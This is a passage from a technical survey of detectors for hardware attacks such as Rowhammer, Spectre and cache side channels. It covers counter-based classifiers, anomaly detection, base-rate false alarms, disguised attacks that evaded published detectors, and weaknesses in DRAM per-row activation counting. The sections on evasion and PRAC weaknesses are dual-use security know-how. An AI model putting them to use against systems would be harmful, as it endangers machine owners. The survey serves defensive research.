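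The Rowhammer rule raised no false alarms on two benchmark suites, SPEC CPU2006 and PARSEC, or during several days of regular work on desktops and servers. This is hard to reconcile with the ANVIL tests, in which four SPEC2006 programs exceeded 20,000 misses in 6 milliseconds almost all the time. That is at least 3.3 million a second, far above both Payer's limit and the 101,000 reported as the highest normal count. Different caches may explain part of the gap. The page-fault condition may also have prevented alarms, because a program with a steady number of page faults never meets it.

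An administrator can see exactly why a fixed rule raised an alarm, but the rule's limits become outdated as memory changes. The worst-case attack on modern memory needs 9,600 activations, less than 2% of the 500,000 misses in the rule. HexPADS also takes only one reading a second, which is too slow to prevent a flip even on DDR3, so it depends on noticing the attacker's long search for weak cells. Payer chose the limits by hand and suggested that machine learning could find better ones.

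### Classifiers trained on attacks

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features and w₀ to wₙ are the weights. Training adjusts the weights until p is close to 1 for most attack examples and close to 0 for most normal examples. The detector raises an alarm when p exceeds a limit such as 0.5.

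Suppose the only feature is misses per thousand instructions, with w₀ = −4 and w₁ = 0.1. The normal program in the table then has a p of 0.02 and the attack loop a p of 0.998. A busy database with 30 misses per thousand instructions has a p of 0.27, which is below the limit but much closer to it than the normal program's. A second feature, such as the TLB ratio, could lower the database's p.

MaDMAN uses logistic regression on a small ARM processor that can count six events at a time, and it reads the counts every millisecond. Polychronou and colleagues trained it to recognise single-sided and double-sided Rowhammer, Spectre and three cache side channels. Ordinary programs cannot use the flush instruction on this processor, so the attacks had to evict data from the cache by other means, which changed their event counts. A classifier using features that earlier researchers chose for Intel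 processors detected fewer than 90% of the attacks.

One of those earlier detectors, by Li and Gaudiot, missed only 0.23% of Rowhammer cases on an Intel machine, according to Polychronou and colleagues. But it read its counters every 100 milliseconds, which is longer than a refresh window.

The normal programs for MaDMAN came from PARSEC and from MiBench, a suite of typical embedded software such as industrial control and telecommunications. Accuracy was 98.96% with no false positives when one program ran at a time, and 100% when up to four shared the processor. The detector slowed other programs by 1.3%.

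The perfect score is probably optimistic. MaDMAN averages its most recent decisions before it raises an alarm. When it averaged only a few, the false positive rate reached 7%. Averaging more brought the rate below 1%, but the detector missed more attacks. The researchers chose the setting that gave a perfect score in their own tests. They also scored whole programs instead of individual readings, so a program could count as correctly classified even if the detector misclassified many of its readings.

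*Vulnerability Assessment of the Rowhammer Attack Using Machine Learning* (France, Mushtaq and colleagues, 2021) ran its tests in gem5, a detailed processor simulator. Besides cache events, the simulator could count row hits and row conflicts, which the counters in a real core can't. Three kinds of neural network classified 10-microsecond periods with 99.88% to 99.98% accuracy.

Two features of the design inflate these figures. The normal programs were STREAM, a benchmark that reads memory in order, and a loop that read random addresses in a 256 KB array. The simulated last-level cache held 512 KB, so the array fitted and the loop rarely needed main memory. Neither program resembles a search through a large table, which is much harder to distinguish from hammering. The researchers also included the periods they had used for training in the test data. They described the study as work in progress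 with limited test cases.

In the simulation, a single limit separated hammering from normal activity when the attack program ran alone. When STREAM ran on a second core, the counts overlapped, and only the trained networks could tell hammering and normal activity apart.

*Vulnerability Assessment for the Rowhammer Attack Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Kolić and Mushtaq, 2024) is more relevant to current machines because its results come from real hardware. Kolić and Mushtaq ran four variants of the attack on three generations of Intel processors (Skylake, Tiger Lake and Alder Lake) with DDR4 and DDR5 memory. They trained logistic regression models and decision trees, which apply a series of thresholds to individual features. The best models exceeded 99.6% accuracy on both 50-microsecond and 1-millisecond samples, and classified each sample in less than half a microsecond.

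The short samples matter most. A 50-microsecond sample covers about 1,090 activations at 46 nanoseconds each, and the worst-case attack of 0.44 milliseconds would span almost nine such samples. A 1-millisecond sample might end only after that attack had flipped a bit, but it is short enough for the longer attacks that get past TRR. The abstract describes the other class only as "no-attack behaviour", so the accuracy is hard to compare with results on named programs.

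Frequent readings also slow the machine down. Gulmezoglu and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 3.5% on a server and 1.6% on a laptop when they read the counters every millisecond, and 7.7% and 24.9% when they read them every 10 microseconds. A detector that samples every 50 microseconds would probably cause a slowdown between these figures, unless the hardware does the reading.

*Machine Learning Based Rowhammer Mitigation* takes that route and reports that its model reliably detected every attack it considered, including Half-Double and Blacksmith, and prevented the bit flips. The model needed less power and chip area than two earlier hardware defences on 40 normal applications from five benchmark suites.

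### Comparing predicted and observed counts

FortuneTeller, by Gulmezoglu and colleagues, is an anomaly detector. A neural network receives the last 100 readings of three counters, taken one millisecond apart, and predicts the next reading. The detector then calculates the average squared difference between prediction and observation:

e = [(y₁ − x₁)² + … + (yₘ − xₘ)²] ÷ m

The predicted counts are y₁ to yₘ, the observed counts are x₁ to xₘ, and m is the number of counters, here three. A high count does not cause an alarm if the network predicted it. For example, a program that regularly loads large files has bursts of cache misses, and the network can learn when they tend to occur. The detector raises an alarm only if the error stays above a limit for 50 readings in a row on a server, or 60 on a laptop.

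The three counters record last-level cache misses and the hits and misses of the level-1 instruction cache. Gulmezoglu and colleagues trained the network on 10 million readings from 67 benchmarks, 100 websites, a web server, a database and office software. They tested it on 173 benchmarks and the other types of software, with up to five programs running at once. FortuneTeller detected every run of Rowhammer on both the server and the laptop. Prime+Probe, a side-channel attack that fills part of the cache and checks what the victim displaces, was the hardest to detect on the server. The false alarm rate was 0.12% per second on the server and 0.09% on the laptop.

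The researchers trained FortuneTeller's network without attack data, but they used attacks in other parts of the design. They chose the three counters by how well each revealed six known attacks, including Rowhammer and Spectre, and set the alarm limit to balance false alarms against missed attacks. The best evidence that FortuneTeller can find a new attack is therefore that it also detected ZombieLoad, a data-leaking attack that became public after they had chosen the counters.

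The software would have fallen behind in continuous use, because each prediction took 2 milliseconds and a new reading arrived every millisecond. Even without that delay, an alarm after 50 milliseconds is too late for the fastest attacks on DDR3.

The table lists the Rowhammer results. The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because some researchers scored whole programs and others scored samples of a few microseconds.

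| Detector | Machine | Time between readings | Normal programs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Intel desktop | 1 second | SPEC CPU2006, PARSEC, days of regular work | test attack detected, no false alarms |
| Polychronou and colleagues | ARM board, DDR3 | 1 millisecond | MiBench, PARSEC | 98.96% accuracy over all attacks |
| France and colleagues | simulated processor | 10-microsecond periods | small random-access loop, STREAM | 99.88% to 99.98% accuracy |
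| Kolić and Mushtaq | three Intel generations, DDR4 and DDR5 | 50 microseconds or 1 millisecond | not named in the abstract | above 99.6% accuracy |
| Gulmezoglu and colleagues | Intel server and laptop | 1 millisecond | 173 benchmark tests, websites, server and office software | every Rowhammer run detected |

Of the five studies, FortuneTeller used the most varied normal programs, so its result is the most convincing for everyday use. Kolić and Mushtaq's study used the most relevant memory.

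### A running sum of cache misses

A detector can monitor the program that needs protection instead of looking for the attacker. *CacheShield* (Briongos, Irazoqui and colleagues, 2017) does this for encryption software. An encryption routine soon has all its data in the cache and then causes almost no last-level cache misses. An attacker observing it has to push some of that data out, so the routine begins to miss. These misses occur even with Flush+Flush, a side-channel attack that causes few cache misses in the attacker's own program.

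Briongos and colleagues compared 30 events and found that last-level cache misses were the most informative. When they grouped readings by similarity using misses alone, 84% to 91% of the attack readings fell into one group. Adding other events reduced that share to between 50% and 60%.

CacheShield reads the number of misses every 100 microseconds and keeps a running sum, a standard method for detecting a sudden change. After reading number k, the sum is

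g_k = max(0, g_(k−1) + ln[(c_k + 1) ÷ (|c_k − a| + 1)])

where c_k is the number of misses in that reading and a is an estimate of the average number during an attack. The sum rises when c_k is closer to a than to zero, falls when it is closer to zero, and never drops below zero. CacheShield updates a after every reading with at least one miss, by taking 95% of the old value and 5% of the new count. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches 10 × ln(a + 1).

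If a is 12 and each reading shows 12 misses, every reading adds ln 13, or about 2.56, to the sum. The sum reaches the alarm limit of 25.6 after ten readings, or 1 millisecond. A reading with no misses subtracts 2.56, and a reading with 6 misses leaves the sum unchanged. Five readings with no misses therefore cancel a disturbance of five readings with 12 misses each, whereas a fixed limit on each reading would have raised an alarm at once.

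In tests with three encryption algorithms and three types of cache attack, CacheShield detected every attack. It took an average of 3 to 5.2 milliseconds to raise an alarm on a desktop machine, and up to 13.4 milliseconds on a virtualised server. One ElGamal encryption took about 11 milliseconds on the desktop, so CacheShield could respond before the encryption finished.

Harmless programs can push the victim's data out of the cache too. The false positive rate on the desktop machine was 0.3% to 4.5% with a database or video streaming in the background, and 11% to 21% with a benchmark that read and wrote memory at random.

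CacheShield assumes that the program it protects normally has almost no cache misses. This holds for a small encryption routine but not for a language model on a CPU, which constantly reads weights from main memory. On an AI server, CacheShield could help protect encryption keys but could hardly protect the model itself. It is also not designed for Rowhammer, which can corrupt a program's data without causing additional cache misses in that program.

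Cloud customers could run CacheShield inside their own virtual machines, but in 2017 most providers let only customers who rented a whole machine use the counters. Briongos and colleagues knew of no cloud provider that monitored its virtual machines for such attacks. They thought providers and operating-system makers were reluctant mainly because of the loss of performance.

Gulmezoglu and colleagues later compared FortuneTeller with four earlier methods, including the running sum, on data from ten normal programs and seven attacks.

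| Method | False positive rate | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FortuneTeller | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Running sum, as in CacheShield | 3% | 10% |
| Sudden jumps in cache hits and misses | 10% | 20% |
| Normal distribution of counts | 21.5% | 37.3% |
| One-class support vector machine | 27.5% | 27.8% |

The comparison puts CacheShield at a disadvantage, because the researchers applied its method to counts from the whole machine, where misses are never close to zero. The poor result of the one-class support vector machine, the method Tang and colleagues used for malware, is more informative. A single boundary around normal behaviour apparently has to be so wide to include web servers, browsers and databases that many attacks also fall inside it.

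### Spectre and suspicious loops

Spectre relies on mispredicted branches, but Polychronou and colleagues found that the typical misprediction rate was lower during the attack than in normal programs. This is probably because the attack runs the same branch many times with a predictable outcome for each misprediction. Gulmezoglu and colleagues also found branch events of little use, since normal programs mispredict many branches too. Their detector and MaDMAN both rely on cache events instead, and probably recognise Spectre mainly by its small, repetitive loop and the cache side channel through which it extracts data.

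AL Zubi and Weissenbacher (2024), in *Statistical Profiling of Micro-Architectural Traces*, criticise the developers of earlier Spectre detectors for choosing events and learning methods without a clear system and often not describing their training and test data. They recorded up to 40 counters in a wide range of situations and ranked the counters statistically. An interim report published by netidee (2025), an Austrian funding programme, describes a project that applies machine learning to counter readings to detect Spectre, Rowhammer and ZombieLoad.

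*LAD-IXoC* (Martínez, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-stage hardware detector that looks for the loops themselves. The first stage stores a short fingerprint of every instruction in the installed programs, together with its address, and raises an alarm if the processor runs an instruction without a matching fingerprint. The second stage counts how often each known instruction repeats within a set period and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit, so it can detect attacks that misuse a legitimate program's code. Both stages share one table, so a check takes only three memory accesses.

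In simulations of Rowhammer and Spectre, fewer than 0.4% of the attack instructions got past the first stage. This figure follows almost entirely from the length of the fingerprints, since an unknown instruction matches an 8-bit fingerprint by chance once in 256 cases, or 0.39%. The first stage in effect blocks all unregistered software, malicious or not, so the result does not show that the detector can recognise an attack by its behaviour. The detector would also have difficulty with programs that generate code while they run, such as web browsers.

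The second stage caught the remaining attacks when its limit was below 100 repetitions, but limits below 50 produced more false alarms. Martínez and colleagues tested it with five small programs, including a sorting routine and a matrix multiplication, none of which ran for more than about 123,000 instructions. AI software spends most of its time in long loops of matrix multiplication, so a limit that works for such short programs may be far too low for a server running a model.

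## False alarms and attacks that look like normal programs

Several of the trained detectors described so far were more than 99% accurate in tests, but attacks were far more common in those tests than they are on a real machine. A server may run for years without an attack. Almost all of its readings are then harmless, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. Most of the tests also used attacks that weren't designed to avoid detection.

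### How many alarms are real

A detector with 99.6% accuracy wrongly flags 0.4% of normal samples if it errs equally often on attacks and on normal activity. If it classifies one sample every millisecond, it would raise four false alarms a second, or about 346,000 a day, for each stream of readings. A server with 64 separately monitored cores would produce about 22 million a day. At the 50-microsecond interval in Kolić and Mushtaq's study, a single core would produce 80 a second.

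Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | normal) × P(normal)]

If one sample in a million comes from an attack and the detector catches 99.6% of those, the result is

0.996 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.996 × 0.000001 + 0.004 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.00025

With a false positive rate of 0.4%, about one in 4,000 of the detector's alarms on the real machine is correct. In a laboratory test where half the samples come from attacks, 99.6% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms on the real machine to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0001%.

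One remedy is to report an attack only after three alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the probability of three consecutive false alarms would be 0.004³, or 0.000000064. At 86.4 million samples a day, the detector would make five or six false reports daily. It would still catch 98.8% of attacks that last for three samples.

The errors are not independent, because a program that resembles an attack in one millisecond is usually still running the same loop in the next. Suppose another false alarm follows each one 90% of the time. The probability of three in a row is then 0.004 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.00324, so it would still happen about 280,000 times a day.

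Results from earlier detectors suggest that errors cluster in this way. In the ANVIL tests, the same four programs exceeded the limit on cache misses almost all the time. FortuneTeller's false alarm rate on a server amounts to about 100 a day, even though each alarm required 50 suspicious readings in a row. If errors were independent, even a detector that was wrong half the time would almost never produce 50 wrong readings in a row. Waiting for repeated alarms mainly removes brief disturbances and random measurement noise, such as the noise that arises when events take turns on a counter. *CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) gives this noise as one reason why counts are hard to interpret.

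### Malware tests with unseen programs

A detector makes more errors on some programs than on others, so its score depends on which programs researchers choose for the test. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*, examined this using 962 malicious programs from 35 families and 962 harmless ones. They ran each program 32 times, for a minute each time, on Windows machines with AMD processors and recorded six events selected statistically from 130.

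They split the data into training and test sets in two ways. When they split it by measurement, different runs of the same program could appear in both sets. When they split it by program, the classifier had never seen any run of the programs in the test, which is closer to what happens when a user encounters new malware. They scored the classifiers with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

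Precision is the share of flagged programs that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious programs that the classifier flags. The averages in the table come from 1,000 rounds of cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

| Classifier | Single test, known programs | Single test, unseen programs | Average, known programs | Average, unseen programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
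| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 84.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Nearest neighbours (compares with the most similar examples) | 83.6% | 80.2% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| AdaBoost (combines many simple classifiers) | 75.0% | 70.3% | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| Naive Bayes (treats features as independent) | 14.3% | 9.9% | 12.2% | 12.2% |

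In the single test, every classifier did worse on unseen programs, and the neural network's score fell by more than half. Such a large drop was not typical, because average scores across repeated rounds hardly changed. Scores did vary more between rounds with unseen programs, and for the random forest, three standard deviations grew from 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points. One test with one selection of programs can therefore give a misleading score, and several of the earlier malware studies reported the result of just such a test. The low scores on known programs are a bigger problem for malware detection than the small average loss on unseen ones.

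Zhou and colleagues calculated that a detector with 80% precision would wrongly flag 264 of the 1,323 executable files in a default Windows 7 installation. This calculation treats the share of alarms that are false, 20%, as the share of harmless files that cause an alarm. In the single test on unseen programs, the random forest had 84.4% precision and 78.4% recall. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 14.5%, or roughly 190 of the Windows files, which is still far too many. At that rate, if one program in a thousand were malicious, only about one alarm in 190 would be real.

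Zhou and colleagues also argue that better classifiers would not solve the problem, because the counts contain no information about a program's purpose. Ransomware and backup software may encrypt a user's files with the same library. They differ in who holds the key, which does not affect any processor event. The researchers put ransomware inside the text editor Notepad++ and tested the six classifiers on the original and altered editors. Five never identified the altered version. The sixth, AdaBoost, had a precision of 50.85%, so nearly half of its alarms were for the original.

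This argument applies less to hardware attacks, because hammering endangers neighbouring rows whatever the program's author intended. In a 2021 follow-up, *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*, the same researchers accept that counters may help detect low-level hardware attacks. They also report that later studies adopted some of their recommendations, such as measuring on real machines instead of virtual ones. They had earlier compared two benchmark programs and found that the counts for most events correlated poorly between real and virtual machines.

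### A disguised attack on the cache

Cache side channels are also hardware attacks, and an attacker can hide them among ordinary activity. *SoK* (Kosasih, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed published detectors for these attacks and found four common shortcomings: the effects of imperfect accuracy, unmeasured slowdown, slow or undocumented detection, and the assumption that attackers would not try to hide. An earlier study of 48 papers, *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023), gives detailed figures.

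Of those 48 papers, 39 measured accuracy, and 32 of these reported some false positives. Kosasih accepted only a false positive rate of zero, which is stricter than necessary if the response to an alarm is harmless. The other criteria, detection time and testing against evasion, are harder to dispute. Only 16 papers measured detection time, and another 15 gave only the time between readings. Twenty-two acknowledged that an attacker might try to avoid detection, but only eight tested this in any form.

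Of the 31 papers that measured slowdown, only three made sure that the detector and the test program shared a processor core. Otherwise, the detector can run on an idle core and seem to cause almost no slowdown. Kosasih's own detector slowed a file compression program by 3.4% when the two could use different cores, and by 51.7% when they had to share one.

Kosasih could not check most of the published results. Code for two detectors was online. Kosasih requested code for the other 46 papers, received 21 replies and obtained code for 13, but only two programs worked as intended. Kosasih therefore also built a new detector similar to the published ones that used a neural network to classify cache events every 100 milliseconds. It made no errors in a test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless programs.

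The detector was much less accurate with shorter intervals. At 10 milliseconds it missed 43% of the attacks, and at 1 millisecond it missed 42.3% and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless programs. According to Kosasih, harmless programs and attacks both have brief periods with very many or very few cache misses, so a short reading may not be representative. The need for longer readings is a particular problem with Rowhammer, which can flip a bit long before a 100-millisecond reading ends.

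The next test put two attacks, Spectre and Flush+Reload, inside a harmless compiler from a standard benchmark suite. Flush+Reload removes shared data from the cache and later checks whether the victim has loaded it again. The table shows the share of runs that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Plain Spectre | Plain Flush+Reload | Either attack, disguised | Compiler without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
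| HexPADS (Payer) | 73% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Depoix and Altmeyer | 100% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Kosasih | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The detector by Depoix and Altmeyer flagged the disguised attacks only because it flagged the compiler in every run, with or without an attack. The other two detectors missed every disguised attack, although the Flush+Reload attack still recovered 436 of the 459 bits of an encryption key.

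The disguise slowed the attack. Collecting enough data took between six minutes and 18 hours, depending on how sparingly the attack ran, but the detector missed even the fastest version. After being retrained with disguised attacks, the detector caught all of them but also flagged the unaltered compiler in every run, because the attacks and the compiler looked the same in its data.

Kosasih and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the counters during their disguised attack and concluded that this kind of detection is "not yet ready for real-world deployment". This is strong evidence against detectors that total up each program's events, because changing the classifier or alarm limit cannot reveal a difference that is not in the data. It is weaker evidence against detectors that use other data, such as the addresses of cache misses.

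### Combining detectors and training on disguised attacks

To make deception harder, *PerSpectron* (2026), a newly posted paper about a hardware detector from before 2022, recommends choosing at random among several detectors so that an attacker cannot adapt to one of them. It also argues that most hardware attacks depend on precise timing, which limits how far an attacker can change them.

Choosing between detectors at random helps if they have different weaknesses. If they all use the same totals and the attack does not change those totals noticeably, switching between them does not help. Shared weaknesses also limit how much combining detectors can reduce false alarms. Requiring two detectors with false positive rates of 0.4% to agree would reduce 346,000 false alarms a day to about 1,400 if their errors were independent, but in practice both would probably flag the same memory-intensive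 programs.

*EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) trains a hardware detector on artificial examples of disguised attacks. One neural network generates sets of counter values that resemble attacks, and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. The generated examples that the detector misclassifies become part of its training data. The aim is to widen the range of behaviour the detector flags until any attack disguised well enough to evade it is too slow to work.

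This detector covers 19 categories of attack, including Rowhammer, and the researchers report a 23.5% improvement against automatically generated attacks. It had very different data from Kosasih's detector, which may explain why Kosasih's retraining failed. Hardware detectors like this one can combine many more events than software can, over periods of a microsecond or less, and can include events from instructions the processor later discards.

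That advantage requires changes to the processor. The training examples are also counter values rather than working programs, so some may not correspond to any possible attack.

### Monitoring the victim

A detector can also monitor the program under attack, as CacheShield does. An attacker can mix an attack with any amount of harmless activity, but a cache attack still has to disturb the victim's cached data to learn anything. CacheShield's weakness is that other programs can disturb the same data by accident.

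Wu, McCamant and colleagues, in *PREDATOR*, reduced this problem by recording where the victim's cache events occur. A busy neighbour displaces data from all over the cache, whereas an attacker keeps displacing the few cache lines that reveal the secret. PREDATOR uses precise sampling to obtain the addresses and compares them with a profile of the program's normal behaviour. In simplified form, the expected share of samples at address a is

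p_a = (E_a + r × N_a) ÷ Σ(E_i + r × N_i)

E_a is the number of cache events the program normally causes at that address, N_a is how strongly other programs affect it, r is the current level of disturbance, and the sum covers all addresses. Out of S samples, the expected number at address a is S × p_a, with a standard deviation of √(S × p_a × (1 − p_a)). If S is 400 and p_a is 1%, the expected number is four, with a standard deviation of about two. Twenty samples at that address would be eight standard deviations above the expected number, even if the whole machine is busy.

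PREDATOR had F1 scores of 95.2% to 100% in tests with two encryption programs, five types of attack and up to 20 other programs running, with a slowdown of about 10%. It usually raised the alarm before the encryption was half finished. A setting with a slowdown of 2.2% was just as accurate for one of the encryption programs, but the alarm came when 97% of the encryption was complete.

PREDATOR also detected deliberately slowed attacks. When an attack ran at one-sixteenth of its normal speed, the detector could no longer recognise it within a single encryption. A slower attack gets less information from each encryption and needs more of them, so Wu and colleagues combined the evidence from several. After 256 encryptions, they detected an attack running at 1/256 of its normal speed.

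Other programs that use the same encryption library are harder to deal with, because they load the displaced data back into the cache. With six such programs running, the F1 score for one of the two encryption programs fell from 99.8% to 88.8%. Such programs also hinder the attacker. In a test on another machine, two of them reduced Flush+Reload's accuracy in identifying a secret bit from 92.1% to 70.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

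Some attacks are hard to detect even by monitoring the victim. Kosasih describes work by Jiang and colleagues in which the attacker targeted programs protected by SGX enclaves and took as little as one bit of the secret from each run. Existing detectors could notice this attack only with many false alarms, and Jiang and colleagues expect any detector that monitors the victim's performance to have the same difficulty. Adding up evidence over many runs, as PREDATOR does, may solve this, but Wu and colleagues did not test PREDATOR against this attack.

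Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)*, let cloud customers monitor their own programs without performance counters, by timing accesses to their own memory. They exclude Rowhammer, which this method can't detect because the attack does not change which of the victim's data is in the cache.

### Responses that tolerate false alarms

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. The table compares three responses to the 346,000 daily false alarms from the earlier example. The refresh takes about 50 nanoseconds for each of twelve rows, and the pause is the one the nohammer module uses. The one minute per investigation is an assumption.

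| Response to each alarm | Time per alarm | Total for one day of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh twelve nearby rows | 0.6 microseconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Stop the core for one DDR3 refresh window | 64 milliseconds | 6.1 hours |
| Ask a person to investigate | 1 minute | 240 days |

ANVIL could tolerate its false positives because it responds to an alarm by refreshing the rows at risk, which does no harm if the alarm is false. The same false positives would make the detector unusable with either of the other two responses. However, a classifier that uses only total counts cannot tell which rows to refresh.

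Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues switch on slower but safer processor modes only when their detector raises an alarm. A defence against Spectre that normally slows programs by 27% then slows them by 1.26%, and another slows them by about 3.5% instead of 74%. Both slowdowns are about 5% of the original, roughly what one would expect if the defences were active 5% of the time. The detector has four false positives per million instructions, which would be 8,000 a second on a core that completes two billion instructions a second. People could not investigate that many alarms, but an automatic and reversible response can handle them.

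Daneshmand and colleagues use two stages. A fast model triggers a response that does not disrupt the program, and a slower model then either cancels that response or starts a stronger one. The false positive rate was at most 0.13% on their own machines and 0.83% on Amazon's cloud, where conditions are less controlled. Their defences slowed a standard benchmark suite by no more than 2.47%.

A low-overhead response also lets a defender lower the alarm threshold and catch weaker signs of an attack. This doesn't help if the detector can't distinguish the attack from normal activity. Kosasih's retrained detector, for example, flagged the compiler in every run, so it would have kept the defence on whenever the compiler was running.

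### Whether Rowhammer is harder to disguise

A cache attack can take 18 hours because the attacker keeps every bit of the key already learned. But a Rowhammer attack loses its progress whenever the memory refreshes the victim row, so the attacker must fit all the necessary activations into one refresh window and cannot slow down below a certain rate.

That minimum rate is low compared with normal memory traffic. A double-sided attack with a threshold of 4,800 activations per aggressor row needs 9,600 activations in 32 milliseconds, or 300,000 a second. At 64 bytes per activation, this is about 19 MB of traffic per second, less than 1% of the 3.2 GB per second that the busy program in the ANVIL example generates. A detector that averages over long periods would measure an even lower rate.

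The attack's concentration on a few rows is much harder to hide. If the busy program reads random addresses in 1 GB of memory, its 1.6 million misses per refresh window are spread over about 131,000 rows, or about 12 activations per row. Each aggressor row has 4,800, about 400 times as many. Adding harmless traffic lowers the attack's share of all misses, which weakens a detector that samples addresses, but it doesn't reduce activations of the aggressor rows. Some harmless programs also use certain rows heavily, so the difference will often be smaller than in this example.

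The attacker's search for weak cells gives the detector many chances to catch the attack. If the detector had an independent 1% chance of detecting each attempt, it would almost certainly detect at least one of a thousand attempts. But missed attacks cluster, as false alarms do, because a disguise that works once will probably work again on the same machine.

Based on these arguments, Rowhammer seems harder to disguise than a cache attack, at least from a detector that can tell rows apart. The experimental evidence is limited, because Kosasih's disguised attacks were Spectre and Flush+Reload, and the malware study by Zhou and colleagues included no hardware attacks.

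## Activation counts and error reports from the memory itself

Every activate command specifies a row, so a counter in the memory controller or the memory chip can record how often each row opens. A detector that uses cache misses can only estimate this, because many misses go to rows that are already open. Counting at the memory also covers traffic from network cards, accesses to uncached memory and attacks split across several cores.

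Activation counts for each row separate attacks from normal work far better than totals for each bank do. Taneja and Qureshi simulated 22 benchmark programs on a DDR5 machine. Each bank handled about 121,000 activations per refresh window on average, but no row had more than 312. The busiest row in Microsoft's study for Sigries had 583. A limit of 1,000 activations per row would have caused no false alarms in either study, and it is well below the 4,800 activations of each aggressor row that a double-sided attack needs on the most vulnerable chips.

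Some ordinary software uses single rows much more heavily. *Siloz* (Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues) warns that activation rates in commodity workloads already exceed Rowhammer thresholds. One cause is the traffic that keeps processors' copies of shared data consistent, which can send the same data to memory repeatedly. The simulated benchmarks ran as separate copies on each core and shared little data, so they would not have revealed this effect. A high row count therefore shows that neighbouring rows are at risk, but does not show whether the activity was deliberate.

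Like ANVIL, a memory controller that counts activations may count the right row but refresh the wrong neighbours. *Rowhammer* (Cojocar and Leong, 2026) adds that manufacturers replace defective rows with spares elsewhere on the chip, which makes it even harder to know which rows are adjacent. A counter inside the chip avoids this problem, but outsiders find it harder to check that it works.

### How PRAC works

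Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC) gives each DRAM row a counter, stored in extra cells in that row. Whenever a row closes, the chip reads the counter, adds one and writes the new value back. This update raises the minimum time between two activations in a bank from 46 to 52 nanoseconds.

When a counter reaches a limit chosen by the manufacturer, the chip sends an alert to the memory controller. The controller may continue normal traffic for up to 180 nanoseconds. It then sends one, two or four refresh management commands, depending on the configuration, and each blocks the whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds, according to *Loaded Dice* (2026).

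During this pause, the chip refreshes two rows on either side of the aggressor and resets the aggressor's counter to zero. It also adds one to the counter of each refreshed row, because a refresh opens the row. *PVAC* (2026) notes that PRAC also counts the openings caused by ordinary refresh commands. Counting refreshes as openings addresses the weakness in TRR that Half-Double exploits. The chip can send another alert only after a minimum number of further activations, so that alerts cannot block the memory completely.

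If the limit is 1,000 activations, an attack at full speed reaches it after 52 microseconds. A single refresh command then takes 0.35 microseconds, less than 1% of that time. If the attack continues, the chip sends several hundred alerts in one 32-millisecond refresh window, whereas ANVIL needed 12 milliseconds to respond once.

The alert matters as much as the counters. Without it, the chip would have to fit its protective refreshes into the regular refresh commands, and an attacker could take advantage of the wait by spreading activations evenly over many rows and dropping each row once the chip has dealt with it. Qureshi (2026), in *SALT*, gives the number of activations that the last remaining row can receive:

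F = A × (ln R + 0.577)

A is the number of activations between two protective refreshes, and R is the number of protective refreshes in one refresh window. Each window has 8,192 regular refresh commands, and about 76 activations fit between one command and the next. With a protective refresh at every command, F is 76 × (9.01 + 0.577), or about 729. With one at every eighth command, F is about 4,570, which is close to the flip threshold of the most vulnerable chips, even with exact counts.

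### Weaknesses of PRAC

PRAC refreshes only two rows on each side, although hammering also disturbs rows further away. Qureshi's example assumes that the disturbance halves with each additional row of distance, the chip raises an alert at every 1,000 activations, and an attacker activates one row 256,000 times. The two nearest rows on each side are refreshed often enough, but the third is never refreshed early and loses as much charge as if its immediate neighbour had been activated 64,000 times. The refreshed rows in between reach a count of only 256, which is too low to cause alerts.

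Qureshi calculates that such an attack could do 3 to 78 times the damage PRAC is meant to allow, depending on how quickly the disturbance fades with distance. This range comes from a model of charge loss, not from a test on chips with PRAC. But experiments support the assumption that distant rows are affected. Besides the flips six rows away mentioned earlier, Qureshi cites an effect called ColumnDisturb, which flipped bits in DDR4 up to 446 rows from the activated row.

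Qureshi's alternative, SALT, counts activations for each subarray, an electrically separate block of rows, and gradually refreshes the whole block. In its basic form, SALT raises an alert after every 26 activations to protect memory with a flip threshold of 1,000. Any busy program would cause such alerts, so they would be almost useless as evidence of an attack, even if SALT is the better defence.

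The same conflict may arise with a remedy for the side channel that PRAC's pauses create. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) proposes sending refresh management commands at fixed times, regardless of memory traffic, and reports a 3.4% slowdown at a flip threshold of 1,024. If these refreshes always came early enough, hammering would no longer cause alerts for a detector to record.

An attacker can also cause pauses deliberately. *JENGA* (2026) uses PRAC as a case study of how defences that count activations can break the predictable timing that real-time systems depend on. Protective refreshes raise the counters of the refreshed rows, which can trigger further refreshes. RowPress poses a different problem for PRAC because it needs few activations, which are what PRAC counts.

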